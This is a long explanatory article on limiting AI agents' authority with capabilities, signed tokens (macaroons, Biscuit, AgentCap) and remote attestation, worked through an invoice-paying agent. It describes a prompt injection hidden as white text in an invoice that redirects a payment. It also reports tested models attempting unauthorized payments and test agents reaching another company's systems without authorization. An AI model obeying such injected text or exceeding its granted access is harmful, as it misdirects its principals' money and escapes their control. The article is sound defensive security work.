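# Tying an AI workload's permissions to verified execution: capability tokens and remote attestation

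## The problem and the basic terms

Binding an AI workload's permissions to verified execution means giving an AI system a narrow permission that works only while the system runs software that someone has checked. The method combines two techniques from computer security, capabilities and remote attestation. A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource together with the operations its holder may perform on it. In remote attestation, a computer uses a signature rooted in its hardware to prove to a distant party which software it has loaded. Engineers have begun to combine the two for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. They hope to support the claim that a particular agent, running in a particular environment, cannot cause a particular harm, which is stronger than the claim that its developer trained it to behave.

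### One agent, two failures

Suppose a company runs an AI agent on servers it rents from a cloud provider. The agent reads invoices and, until Friday, may pay each of two suppliers, A and B, a total of up to 500 euros. In the crudest set-up, the company gives the agent a credential, a long string of characters that the bank's payment service accepts from anyone who sends it. The company writes the limits into the agent's instructions, so the bank never sees them.

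A technician at the cloud provider might read the credential out of the server's memory, or it might turn up in a log file. Anyone who copies it can then use it from any computer. Security engineers call such a credential a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that any holder can use in the same way, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The specification covers OAuth, a common protocol for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf, and advises against putting tokens in web addresses, partly because servers are so likely to log them.

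The other failure, prompt injection, requires no theft. Suppose an invoice arrives with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to pay account C instead because supplier A has changed banks. A language model receives the company's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text, so it may follow the instruction in the invoice. If it does, the agent orders the payment with its own valid credential, from its own server, while running exactly the software that the company approved. *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that attackers can inject a prompt or steal a credential "without any change to the underlying model".

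These failures call for different remedies. If the credential worked only for the company's attested agent, a copy would be useless elsewhere, but the injected payment would still go through because the attested agent itself orders it. A permission that names A, B and 500 euros stops the payment to account C, no matter who requests it. But with that permission alone, a thief could still send A and B up to 1,000 euros that the company may not owe them. The possible loss is much smaller but not eliminated, which is why the company would want both restrictions.

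Limits on AI that outsiders can check gained attention after July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI reached another company's systems without authorization. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quoted the vendor OPAQUE as arguing that written policies and sandbox settings do not by themselves prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE has an interest in this argument because it sells confidential-computing products, but the narrow claim seems right.

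### The terms a payment needs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds two requirements. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two different inputs that give the same output. So if the company publishes the hash of its agent program, anyone can check whether a program file is identical to it, because changing even one character would change the hash.

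A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key made the signature and that nobody has altered the data since. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the system's security depends on keeping the private key secret. This is why so many agent designs focus on where a key is stored and who can access it.

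A nonce is an unpredictable value that the checking party sends and the other party must include in what it signs. Without one, somebody could record a valid proof from the agent's server and replay it later from a server that runs something else.

A separate problem is that the cloud provider controls the rented server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or changing its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper from an industry group, lists its three attributes as data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Confidentiality keeps the provider's technician from reading the payment agent's keys. The two kinds of integrity keep the technician from editing the payment limits or the program that applies them.

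A measurement is a hash of the code and configuration that the machine loads into the environment. Remote attestation carries the measurement to someone who can act on it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the internet's main standards body, supply the usual names for the roles. One of their examples is a bank system that refuses to deal with any system not known to be in a good state. With a nonce, the exchange for the payment agent could run like this:

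1. The verifier, a service that the bank trusts to judge such proofs, sends a nonce to the agent's server.
2. The hardware signs the measurement together with the nonce. This signed report is the evidence.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the measurement that the approved version of the agent should have. It then issues its judgement, the attestation result.
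4. The bank, as relying party, applies its own rules to that result and decides whether to accept orders from the agent.

The bank may also run the verifier itself. Birkholz and colleagues note that a correct nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and that the signed values may date from when the machine started.

A capability for this agent would be a reference to the payment service that allows payments to A and B, up to 500 euros each, until Friday, and nothing else. Capabilities have a long history in operating systems. A capability still needs an enforcement point, the place where something checks each order against the permission before money moves. Here it could be a gateway in front of the bank's payment system. Das (2026) calls this point a "finality sink" in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, an individual Internet-Draft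 and therefore work in progress. Other examples in the draft include the step at which a database commits a change and the controller of an industrial device.

### The parts of an AI workload

"The agent" is a loose name for several things, and an attacker can change one of them while leaving the rest alone.

| Part | In the payment example | How it alone can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained numbers that make up the language model | Someone substitutes a retrained model |
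| Prompts | The company's instructions about A, B, 500 euros and Friday | Text in an invoice overrides them |
| Program around the model | The code that feeds invoices to the model and turns its output into payment orders | A changed line skips the limit check |
| Tools | The payment service and an email account, with their credentials | Someone copies a credential |
| Data | Invoices, the supplier list, notes from earlier runs | Someone forges an invoice |

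Otsuka and colleagues divide the parts differently, into four kinds of identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organization has delegated. They use "workload" for the running process alone, whereas here an AI workload is the running job with all the parts in the table. Their division helps show that the parts change at different rates. Weights stay fixed until somebody retrains the model, a configuration may last for one task, and one configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous processes. Data changes with every invoice. A measurement that the hardware takes at start-up can cover the weights and the program, if the designers include them, but not an invoice that arrives later.

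They also write that a credential that a platform issues to a running process "authenticates the container and not the content". The bank would learn that a recognized process had contacted it, but would have no guarantee about what that process will do next.

### Four questions

Das separates four questions under the names identity, trust, authority and finality. In plain words:

- Which workload is this?
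- What environment does it run in?
- What may it do?
- Where does an operation take effect, and has the required check happened there?

It's easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. An attacker could rent the same type of server, load an identical copy of the payment agent and obtain a genuine attestation with the right measurement. The environment would be fine, but the workload would belong to the wrong person. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example from an office, where a company that attests the laptops on its network wants to admit only the ones it owns, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

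The gap between environment and authority shows up over time. Suppose the bank accepts the agent's attestation in the morning. At noon the agent reads an invoice and proposes to pay 100 euros to account A. An hour later it reads another and proposes to send 100,000 euros to a different account. The software hasn't changed, so the attestation result may still be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the second payment is allowed. Das uses nearly these figures to argue that permission for one transfer must not become permission for another just because the workload and its environment stay the same. A permission that covered "transfer" without fixing the destination, amount and currency would allow both payments. The draft presents its scheme as an addition to attestation, whose designers never claimed that it decides individual payments. The draft does not claim that working code or measured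 results exist yet.

The last question depends partly on how the systems are connected. A policy service could correctly refuse the payment to account C, but the refusal would not stop the payment if the bank still accepts orders that never passed through that service.

### The argument under test

Put together, the pieces are supposed to support the following argument.

1. The hardware reports truly which software the machine loaded.
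2. The measurement covers the parts that enforce the permissions.
3. Only the measured workload can use the permission, and it cannot widen it.
4. Every protected effect passes an enforcement point.
5. The permitted operations, singly and combined, exclude the harm.

Conclusion: the workload cannot cause the harm.

Let P be the set of operations that the permission allows. Premises 1 to 4 establish that every protected effect the workload can bring about comes from operations in P. Premise 5 is that no operation or sequence of operations in P amounts to the harm. The conclusion follows if "protected effect" covers every effect by which the workload could do the harm, so any useful disagreement is about whether the premises are true of a particular system.

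Premise 1 depends on the hardware's manufacturer. The verifier accepts the hardware's signature because it has stored a key it trusts, usually the manufacturer's. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the signing environment, or the factory process that supplies its keys, can forge evidence. A thief could then pass off an ordinary laptop as the company's TEE.

What premise 2 requires depends on where the limits are applied. If a program running beside the model in the TEE applies them, the measurement has to cover both that program and the file that holds the number 500. If the file is loaded later from an unmeasured disk, somebody could change 500 to 50,000 and the attestation would still succeed. Das states the general rule that a successful result establishes nothing about properties that nobody measured, claimed or appraised. If the bank applies the limits itself, the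 agent's measurement needs to establish less and serves mainly to ensure that only the intended agent can use the permission. The company must then trust the bank's software to apply the limits.

A bearer token fails the first half of premise 3. The usual fix is proof of possession, in which the agent must also show that it holds a private key, ideally one that never leaves the TEE. The second half matters when the agent delegates. If it hands supplier B's invoices to a helper agent, the helper should receive a permission for B alone that it cannot turn into one for A or for 900 euros. Otsuka and colleagues treat it as a defining constraint of delegated authority that each handover must narrow the permitted actions. Premise 3 does not protect against prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction in an invoice is still the measured workload using its own permission.

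Premise 4 applies an old requirement to AI workloads. Since the early 1970s, designers of secure operating systems have wanted the component that checks access to run every time, resist tampering and be impossible to bypass. The payment agent has an email account, so it could bypass the check by asking a clerk in the finance department, who has much wider authority, to pay account C. No bank gateway would detect this. Das concedes that the guarantee fails if another path can produce the same effect, and leaves it to implementers to find all such paths.

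Cryptography does not help with premise 5. The permission excludes the harm "money reaches someone other than A or B", but not the harm "the company pays for goods it never received". A forged invoice in A's name for 400 euros is enough to cause the second harm, even with genuine hardware, a correct measurement, an uncopied key and a gateway that checks every order. The words "and combined" also matter, because a gateway that checked each order separately would pass twenty payments of 500 euros to A, 10,000 euros in all, with no single order above the limit. To enforce the company's actual rule, the gateway has to keep a running total, and two gateways serving the same agent have to share it.

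## Capabilities: references that carry their own permissions

Premise 3 requires that the payment agent be unable to widen its own permission. Operating-system designers faced much the same requirement in the 1960s, when many people's programs began to share one computer. Some earlier machines already addressed memory in similar ways, but *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 survey, traces the word "capability" to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who introduced it in 1966.

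In their design, each running computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies which actions the computation may perform on it, such as reading, writing or executing. It also records whether the computation owns the object, since an owner may delete it and decide who else gets access. The program refers to a capability only by its position in the list. If position i holds the pair (o, R), where o is an object and R is a set of permitted actions, then a request for action r through position i applies to o and succeeds only if r is in R. The supervisor, the core of the operating system, maintains the list, so a program cannot forge a reference by writing its own entry.

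Unix has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, Unix gives it a small number, which is the position of an entry in a table that only the core of the system can change. The entry identifies the file and the permitted actions, and its presence shows that the program has access. The file name "/etc/passwd" is not a capability, even with the words "read and write" added, because anyone can type them.

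### One table, read two ways

An access matrix has a row for each subject, meaning whoever acts, and a column for each resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, take this picture from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. For the company with the payment agent, it might look like this:

| | Payments to A | Payments to B | Payments to C | Supplier list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
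| Payment agent | up to 500 euros | up to 500 euros | none | read |
| Finance clerk | any amount | any amount | any amount | read, change |
| Auditor | view | view | view | read |

Each column is an access control list. If the bank works this way, it stores a list for payments to supplier A that names the agent, the clerk and the auditor. The agent sends the order "400 euros to A" with proof of its identity, and the bank looks for that identity on A's list.

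Each row is a C-list. The agent holds three references, and it pays A by using the one for paying A, which both identifies the account and authorizes the payment. Because the cell under C is empty, the agent has no reference through which to order a payment to C, whereas with access lists it could order the payment and the bank would have to refuse it.

### How references spread

A C-list changes as a program runs, so its safety depends on the rules for adding entries. The strictest rules belong to the object-capability model. In this model a system consists of objects, each with its own code and hidden internal data, that interact only by sending messages along references they hold. An object can obtain a reference in four ways:

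- **Initial conditions.** The object has the reference when the system starts. The company could start the agent with references for paying A and paying B.
- **Parenthood.** An object that creates another obtains the only reference to it. When the agent creates a helper, nobody else can contact the helper at first.
- **Endowment.** The creator gives the new object some of its own references. The helper might start with the reference for paying B.
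- **Introduction.** An object with references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other. The agent could later send the helper its reference for paying A.

If nobody can forge a reference, an object can get one only in these four ways. Introduction only connects objects that a chain of references already joined, and creation only connects a new object to the group its creator belongs to. By induction, two groups of objects with no chain between them at the start, in either direction, will never be connected. This is true whatever code the objects run, which is useful when one of them contains a language model whose output nobody can fully predict.

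The payment agent is less cleanly separated. It has a reference to the bank's gateway, which has references to every account, including C's. Only the gateway's code prevents it from sending the agent a broader reference in a reply. So this part of the argument doesn't depend on the agent's code, but the company still has to trust the gateway's.

Most common programming languages also break the rules. Ordinary Java code can import the standard file module and open a file by name without being given a reference to it. Joe-E, a restricted version of Java, closes loopholes like this.

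### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. The staff wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file there called STAT, so they let it write to any file in that directory. The directory also contained BILL, the file with the customers' billing information.

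Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user chose BILL, the file in SYSX that stored billing information. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the debugging output to overwrite the billing information because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write any file in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added an operation that let a program choose between its own permission and its user's. Some programs soon needed more than two sources of permission, and the operation covered only permissions for files.

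Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting for two parties and had no way to specify which one a request was for. Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for permissions that a program exercises without selecting them. The compiler requested only to open BILL for writing, and the system checked all of the compiler's permissions for one that would allow it. Under Hardy's capability solution, the compiler would hold one reference to STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging output instead of a file name. A user with no reference to BILL could not direct the output there.

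The payment agent with the crude credential is in the same position as the compiler. An invoice supplies the account number, the company's credential supplies the authority, and the bank sees a valid order. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack more narrowly, as one in which the agent has access to something that the user who started the task does not. In its example, an employee asks an agent to list everyone's salary. The injected invoice would not meet this definition, since the company that started the task may pay anyone. It does fit Hardy's description, because the person who chose the bank account is not the person who gave the authority to pay.

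Agent software still allows this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three toolkits for building agents. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can call, but none has a mandatory check on the values in each call, such as the destination account. (The preprint uses "capability gating" for the limit on tools, a different sense of "capability" from the one used here.) In a demonstration, LangChain's normal code changed a payout account to one the attacker had chosen. The demonstration used a preset model output and a mock payment system, so it shows how the software handles a harmful call but doesn't measure how often a model would make one.

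On that question, Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models in a sandbox. Cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action on average 60 percent of the time and flagship models 19 percent, with wide variation in both groups. The preprint also presents a control, ScopeGate, that compares each account with a list the model cannot change. It blocked all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals and try again. These are one researcher's tests of his own tool, but they show that a sufficiently detailed list can stop the payment to C without capabilities.

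Now suppose the agent must present a specific reference to make a payment, and has references only for paying A and B. The invoice can contain C's account number, but that number is not a reference. However, a language model produces text, so the program around it has to turn the word "A" into the reference for paying A. If the program looks only in a table of the agent's two references, it finds no match for "C". If it uses a bank-wide directory that returns a working reference for any name, the agent has ambient authority again and the injection succeeds.

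References help much less when the agent already holds the one the attacker wants it to use. Text in B's invoice could tell the agent to send 300 euros to A, and the agent has a valid reference for that. Miller and colleagues admit that removing ambient authority doesn't guarantee an unconfused deputy. The program must also keep track of what each permission is for, and they compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring to open a door.

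A language model may not track this reliably, so building the purpose into the set-up would be safer. The company could start a new agent for each invoice and give it only the reference for the supplier who sent it. The agent handling B's invoice could then do nothing with A's account. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that delegate work to one another, goes further and records a purpose and a named holder in each capability. Neither measure would detect a forged invoice from B for a payment to B.

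### Narrowing a reference

The 500-euro limit has to come from somewhere. In an object-capability system, the company can write it as an ordinary object. Suppose the company holds a reference P through which it can pay anyone. It creates a wrapper W that holds P and accepts one kind of request, an amount to pay to B. When a request arrives, W does the following:

1. It checks that Friday has not passed.
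2. It checks that this amount plus everything already paid comes to no more than 500 euros.
3. If both checks succeed, it orders the payment to B through P and adds the amount to its total.

The company gives the agent W and keeps P. Since objects hide their internal data, the agent cannot extract P from W. This is attenuation, and the agent can do it too, without asking the company. It might create W2, which holds W and has a limit of 200 euros, for a helper. Whatever the code of W2 does, it can reach the bank only through W, so

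effects through W2 ⊆ effects through W ⊆ effects through P,

as long as nobody puts a further reference into W2.

Two helpers whose wrappers both lead to W share its 500 euros, while two separate copies of W, each attached directly to P, would allow 1,000 in total. If the bank answered each payment with an object that could also change the payee, and W passed that object to the agent, the agent could use it without W's checks. Programmers prevent this with a membrane, a wrapper that also wraps every object passing through it.

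### Three objections and a reply from 2003

Critics have long said that capabilities are just another form of access list, that nobody can revoke them, and that they cannot confine a program. Miller and colleagues wrote their paper to answer all three criticisms.

They agree that the rows and columns of a matrix contain the same facts at any one moment. But they find differences in how the cells may change, which the matrix doesn't show. An access list has to name subjects, so it works best with a stable set of them, such as user accounts, while a C-list easily handles programs that constantly create other programs. An access-list system also needs separate names for resources, and a program can have a resource's name without having permission to use the resource. That is how the user at Tymshare could direct the compiler to BILL.

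Only the point about names is a matter of principle. The paper describes the point about subjects as true of the access-list systems its authors knew, and it is less true now because cloud platforms issue identities to individual running processes. For a single agent with a fixed list of payees, I expect a careful access list and a C-list to permit the same payments. The difference should grow once the agent creates helpers.

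The objection about revocation is correct that nobody can take away a reference once the agent holds it, but the company can plan ahead and give the agent a reference it can switch off. It creates two linked objects, F and R. The agent receives F, which passes every message to R, and R passes it on to W. To end the agent's access, the company tells R to drop its reference to W. The agent still has F, but messages sent through F no longer reach W. A helper that received F from the agent loses access at the same moment. Miller and colleagues credit the method to a 1974 thesis by David Redell. The method cannot reverse a payment that has already gone through, and it doesn't work if the company gave the agent W directly.

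Confinement means keeping a program from passing on what it has. *User and Process Identity in Access Control*, a student paper, summarizes Lampson's 1973 problem: a customer runs an untrusted program and wants to stop it from leaking confidential input to the program's owner. W. E. Boebert argued in 1984 that pure capability systems cannot enforce such limits. In his example, Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance. Bob may read the low-level memory but must not write to it, since he could copy secrets there. Alice has a capability to write to the low-level memory and stores it in that memory. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to write there too.

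Boebert's argument assumes that capabilities can travel wherever data can. In most capability systems, however, the core of the operating system keeps the two apart, so permission to read data from a segment does not include permission to take capabilities out of it. Bob could therefore read Alice's data without obtaining her capability. The object-capability model also requires Alice to have a reference to Bob before she can give him any other reference.

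The disagreement comes partly from different pictures of a capability. Many people imagine a key that its owner can copy for anybody. Miller and colleagues compare that picture with the other two:

| | Access lists | Copyable keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming a resource always bring permission to use it? | no | no | yes |
| Must a program select the permission it uses? | no | yes | yes |
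| Can a resource hold permissions of its own? | not specified | no | yes |
| Must the giver already have access to the receiver? | not specified | no | yes |

The objections about revocation and confinement are correct for copyable keys. The forwarding trick needs resources that can hold references, and confinement needs control over who can give a permission to whom. The paper concedes that Boebert's result is valid wherever a system cannot distinguish a capability from ordinary data. This matters for AI agents because a permission sent over a network as a string of characters is ordinary data, and an agent with an email account could email it to anyone.

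The agent could leak information without leaking a permission. If it may pay A and write a description with each payment, it can put a confidential figure in the description. The company would have to limit what passes through each reference as well as who holds it.

Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list message with the same title as the paper, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that it "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the model. Frantz, whom the paper thanks for his help, concedes only "an overtone of annoyance".

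Leichter's complaint seems weak on revocation, since F and R are ordinary objects that any programmer could write. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro say that earlier proofs against capabilities considered only changes to the graph of who has access to what, and left out what objects such as R do with the messages they receive. Leichter's complaint is stronger on confinement, because the reply there does add the condition that capabilities be kept separate from data, although many capability systems already met it.

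### Cost and convenience

Most software doesn't use capabilities, despite their usefulness. Hardy's team at first feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage, but he reports that the team's systems usually turned out smaller than comparable access-list systems, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He gives no figures, and he worked for the company behind KeyKOS, a capability operating system. He also warns that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to add capabilities to existing agent software.

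Convenience is probably the bigger obstacle. With ambient authority, a programmer writes a file's name and the program works. With capabilities, someone has to decide which references each part of the program needs and pass them through every layer. Older programs that open files by name need changes. Capabilities have survived mainly where designers accepted this work, as in the seL4 operating-system kernel and FreeBSD's Capsicum. Capsicum can stop a program from looking up files by name, leaving it with the references it has received. Some processors, such as those based on CHERI, enforce capabilities in hardware.

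Ryan Hurst, who has co-written several internet security standards, argues in *Ambient Authority Won Because It Was Convenient* (2026, on his site Unmitigated Risk) that capability systems lost "on cost, not merit", and that AI agents change the economics enough to make them practical again. Semgrep, a security vendor, also recommends capabilities in its blog post *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), and expects agents to multiply the number of programs an attacker can confuse.

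There are good reasons to think they are right about agents like the one that pays invoices. Such an agent reads text from strangers all day, so ambient authority is riskier than it was when a programmer ran a compiler a few times an hour. The job is also narrow, and the company's software can already identify the supplier each invoice should concern, so it could create the right reference automatically.

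Open-ended work is harder. If a manager asks an agent to find out why sales fell, nobody can list in advance every file and service it will need. The agent would have to keep asking for new references, and a tired employee might start approving broad ones, restoring much of the ambient authority the company wanted to remove. How far agents change the balance therefore depends on how much of their work people can specify in advance.

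## Signed capability tokens and how they are narrowed

The wrapper W in the payment example works because one system runs all the objects involved and prevents them from forging references. The company and its bank share no such system. Anything the agent sends to the bank travels over the internet as a string of characters, which anyone could type. A capability token therefore relies on cryptography. It contains the permission in readable form, along with a tag or signature that nobody can produce without the right key. This lets the bank detect a forged or altered permission but not a copied token, so the token is a copyable key in Miller and colleagues' terms.

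### Macaroons: a chain of keyed hashes

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed a token whose permissions its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a hash function that takes a key and a message and returns a short tag. Someone without the key can't compute the tag for a message or recover the key from tags they have seen.

Suppose the bank gives the company a macaroon for paying anyone from its account. The bank chooses a secret root key K and a public identifier, id, that lets it find K again later. It computes the first tag,

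t0 = HMAC(K, id),

and sends id and t0 to the company. The company doesn't want the agent to pay just anyone, so it adds three restrictions, which the paper calls caveats:

1. **Supplier.** t1 = HMAC(t0, "supplier is A or B")
2. **Amount.** t2 = HMAC(t1, "total per supplier is at most 500 euros")
3. **Expiry.** t3 = HMAC(t2, "time is before Saturday 00:00")

Each tag is the key for the next one. The agent receives id, the text of the three restrictions and t3, but none of the earlier tags.

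To pay 400 euros to A, the agent sends the macaroon with its order. The bank looks up K, recomputes the chain from id through the three restrictions and compares the result with t3. If they match, it checks that the order satisfies every restriction. A restriction that the bank cannot confirm counts as a failure, so a misspelled restriction makes the token useless rather than broader.

The agent can narrow the token further in the same way for a helper that handles only B's invoices. It computes t4 = HMAC(t3, "supplier is B") and gives the helper id, the four restrictions and t4. To pay A, the helper would have to delete the fourth restriction and present t3. It has only t4, and getting t3 from t4 would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output. Deleting the amount limit from the middle of the chain is no easier, since the helper would need t1. The helper could add a restriction reading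 "supplier is A, B or C" and compute a valid tag for it, but the bank would still apply the earlier restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues derive this protection from standard assumptions about HMAC and cite full proofs by Adriana López-Alt for three versions of the construction.

The protection works only against someone who never had an earlier tag. The agent still has t3, and the company still has t0. A thief who finds t0 on the company's server can pay anyone.

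HMAC also protects only the words "at most 500 euros", so the bank has to keep the running total, which W kept as part of its own data. Because a macaroon permits everything that its restrictions don't exclude, an old token may cover operations that the bank introduces later. For instance, the agent's macaroon might allow a standing order to A if the bank began to accept standing orders. Birgisson and colleagues discuss a storage service that adds a delete operation after issuing tokens. They suggest that the service refuse the new operation unless a newer token allows it, or that tokens specify which version of the service they are for.

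A restriction can also require approval from another party. For example, the company could require a fresh confirmation from its accounting system that the invoice matches a purchase order. The company would choose a new key and encrypt one copy for the accounting system, together with the condition to check, and another for the bank, using the current tag. If it finds a matching purchase order, the accounting system uses the new key to make a second macaroon, called a discharge. The agent sends both macaroons to the bank, which can recompute the tag, decrypt its copy of the key and check the discharge. The bank and the accounting system never have to communicate with each other. This restriction would stop the forged 400-euro invoice in A's name, provided nobody had also forged the purchase order.

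### Biscuit: tokens that anyone can check

Anyone who checks a macaroon needs K, and anyone who has K can create a macaroon with no restrictions. This is acceptable while the bank both issues and checks the tokens. If another firm ran the gateway in front of the payment system, the bank would have to share K with that firm so it could check tokens, which would also let it create them. Macaroons are also weak evidence in a dispute, because the bank could have computed any of the tags itself.

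Biscuit, a token format that draws on macaroons, replaces the keyed hashes with digital signatures. Biscuit's documentation describes a token as a list of blocks, of which the first grants rights and the later ones restrict them. The chain works like this:

1. The issuer writes the first block, B0, and generates a fresh key pair. It signs B0 and the new public key with its root private key, and puts the new private key in the token.
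2. A holder who wants to narrow the token writes a block B1 and generates another key pair. The holder signs B1 and the newest public key with the private key found in the token.
3. The holder then removes that private key, puts the newest one in its place and passes the token on.

The recipient cannot go back to the broader token, because the private key that signed B1 is gone. Anyone with the issuer's root public key can check the whole chain but cannot use that key to create tokens. A holder can also seal a token by replacing the last private key with a signature made with that key, as Biscuit's Haskell library does. After that, nobody can add a block, though anyone can still copy the token.

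Restrictions in a macaroon are plain bytes, and each service has to decide how to write and interpret them. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives this as a reason to develop a common language for rights and restrictions, based on the logic language Datalog. The richer language creates a new risk, since a holder can write a statement such as "this token may pay C" in a later block. By default, the bank's rules ignore that statement because, according to Biscuit's specification, they use only facts from the first block and from the bank itself. In the specification's example, a token grants the right to read one file, the holder adds a right to read a second, and the check for the second file fails.

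Speed is the usual argument for macaroons, but it is a poor reason to choose them for an agent, because a language model takes far longer to produce an order than any of the cryptographic operations take. On a processor that was already old in 2014, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 for an RSA signature, an older kind of digital signature. Creating an RSA key pair took 54,000 microseconds, and a Biscuit-style chain needs a new key pair for every narrowing, though newer signature schemes are much faster. Standards may matter more. In a talk, Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons. Biscuit has a written specification and has been an Eclipse Foundation project since 2025.

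### What a thief gains

Macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens unless a restriction ties them to a key. A thief who copies the agent's macaroon can therefore use it within its limits until the end of Friday.

With proof of possession, the token contains a public key and the agent keeps the matching private key. For each order, the bank sends a nonce and the agent signs it together with the order. If the agent signed only the nonce, someone relaying the messages could attach the signature to a different order. Birgisson and colleagues show that an ordinary restriction can require this by stating that the request must include a message signed with a particular key. Madden also lists OAuth's key-confirmation field among the restrictions a macaroon can contain. The agent could therefore tie a bearer macaroon to the helper's key before sending it.

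| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Token tied to a private key |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Can order payments within its limits | Cannot order anything |
| The token and a recording of one signed order | Can order payments within its limits | Can repeat that order if the bank accepts an old nonce |
| The token and the private key | Can order payments within its limits | Can order payments within its limits |
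| Influence over the agent through an invoice | Can make the agent order payments within its limits | Can make the agent order payments within its limits |

With proof of possession, the agent therefore has to protect its private key rather than the token. It never has to send the key to anyone and can keep it in its TEE. The last row is the same for both tokens because neither protects against prompt injection.

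### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies signed tokens to individual tool calls. The system sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to other software. Whenever the model proposes a call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token for it. A separate gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

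Each token has 13 fields. The values here come from the paper's sample banking policy where it gives them.

| Purpose | Fields | In the banking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who and when | token identifier, agent, session, time of issue, expiry | expires after 30 seconds |
| What the agent may do | action, resource, declared intent, call budget | write, bank transfers, paying a bill or sending a payment, one call |
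| Conditions at issue | trust score, required permissions, forbidden combinations | score of at least 0.8, permission to read the balance, no conflicting financial permission |
| Record | reference to the audit log | – |

The signature stops anyone from changing these fields, and the gateway can verify it without contacting the policy engine. Because a token's status can change after signing, the gateway checks at the time of the call whether the token has expired or been revoked and how many calls remain. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the token's action and resource match the call. Suresh and Gao do not describe a proof of possession for the agent's identity, so it is unclear how well the system would stop a thief from using a copied token.

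None of the 13 fields holds the recipient or the amount. Before it issues the token, the policy engine checks the recipient by tracking where the value came from. If account C appears only in an invoice, which the policy labels as untrusted, the engine refuses. If the company's own instructions also contain the account number, the engine accepts it. The design then relies on the MCP wrapper, the software that requests the token, to forward the same call that the engine approved. The paper lists this wrapper as a trusted component.

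Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. They ran two OpenAI models on each, with and without AgentCap.

| Test | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
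| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeeded required only a misleading text answer, which no check on tools would catch. In others, the policy did not protect the argument that the attacker changed, or did not label the field containing the attacker's value as untrusted.

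The reductions are large, but the test setup was favourable. Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the descriptions of the users' tasks, then froze them before the test. A company with an open-ended agent has no such list of tasks. Suresh and Gao also ran each condition only once, and they took the attacks from existing benchmarks, so nobody had designed them to get around AgentCap.

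The results are also better evidence for the policy checks than for signed tokens, because when the engine refuses a payment to C, no token is created. A smaller test in the paper supports this reading. In it, a simpler system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before the budget ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work.

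### Ten calls become thirty

An agent with an AgentCap token can delegate it to another agent in the same session. Suppose the parent token has action a, resource r, call budget b, expiry e and remaining delegation depth d, meaning the number of further handovers it allows. A child token with the values a′, r′, b′, e′ and d′ is valid only if

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

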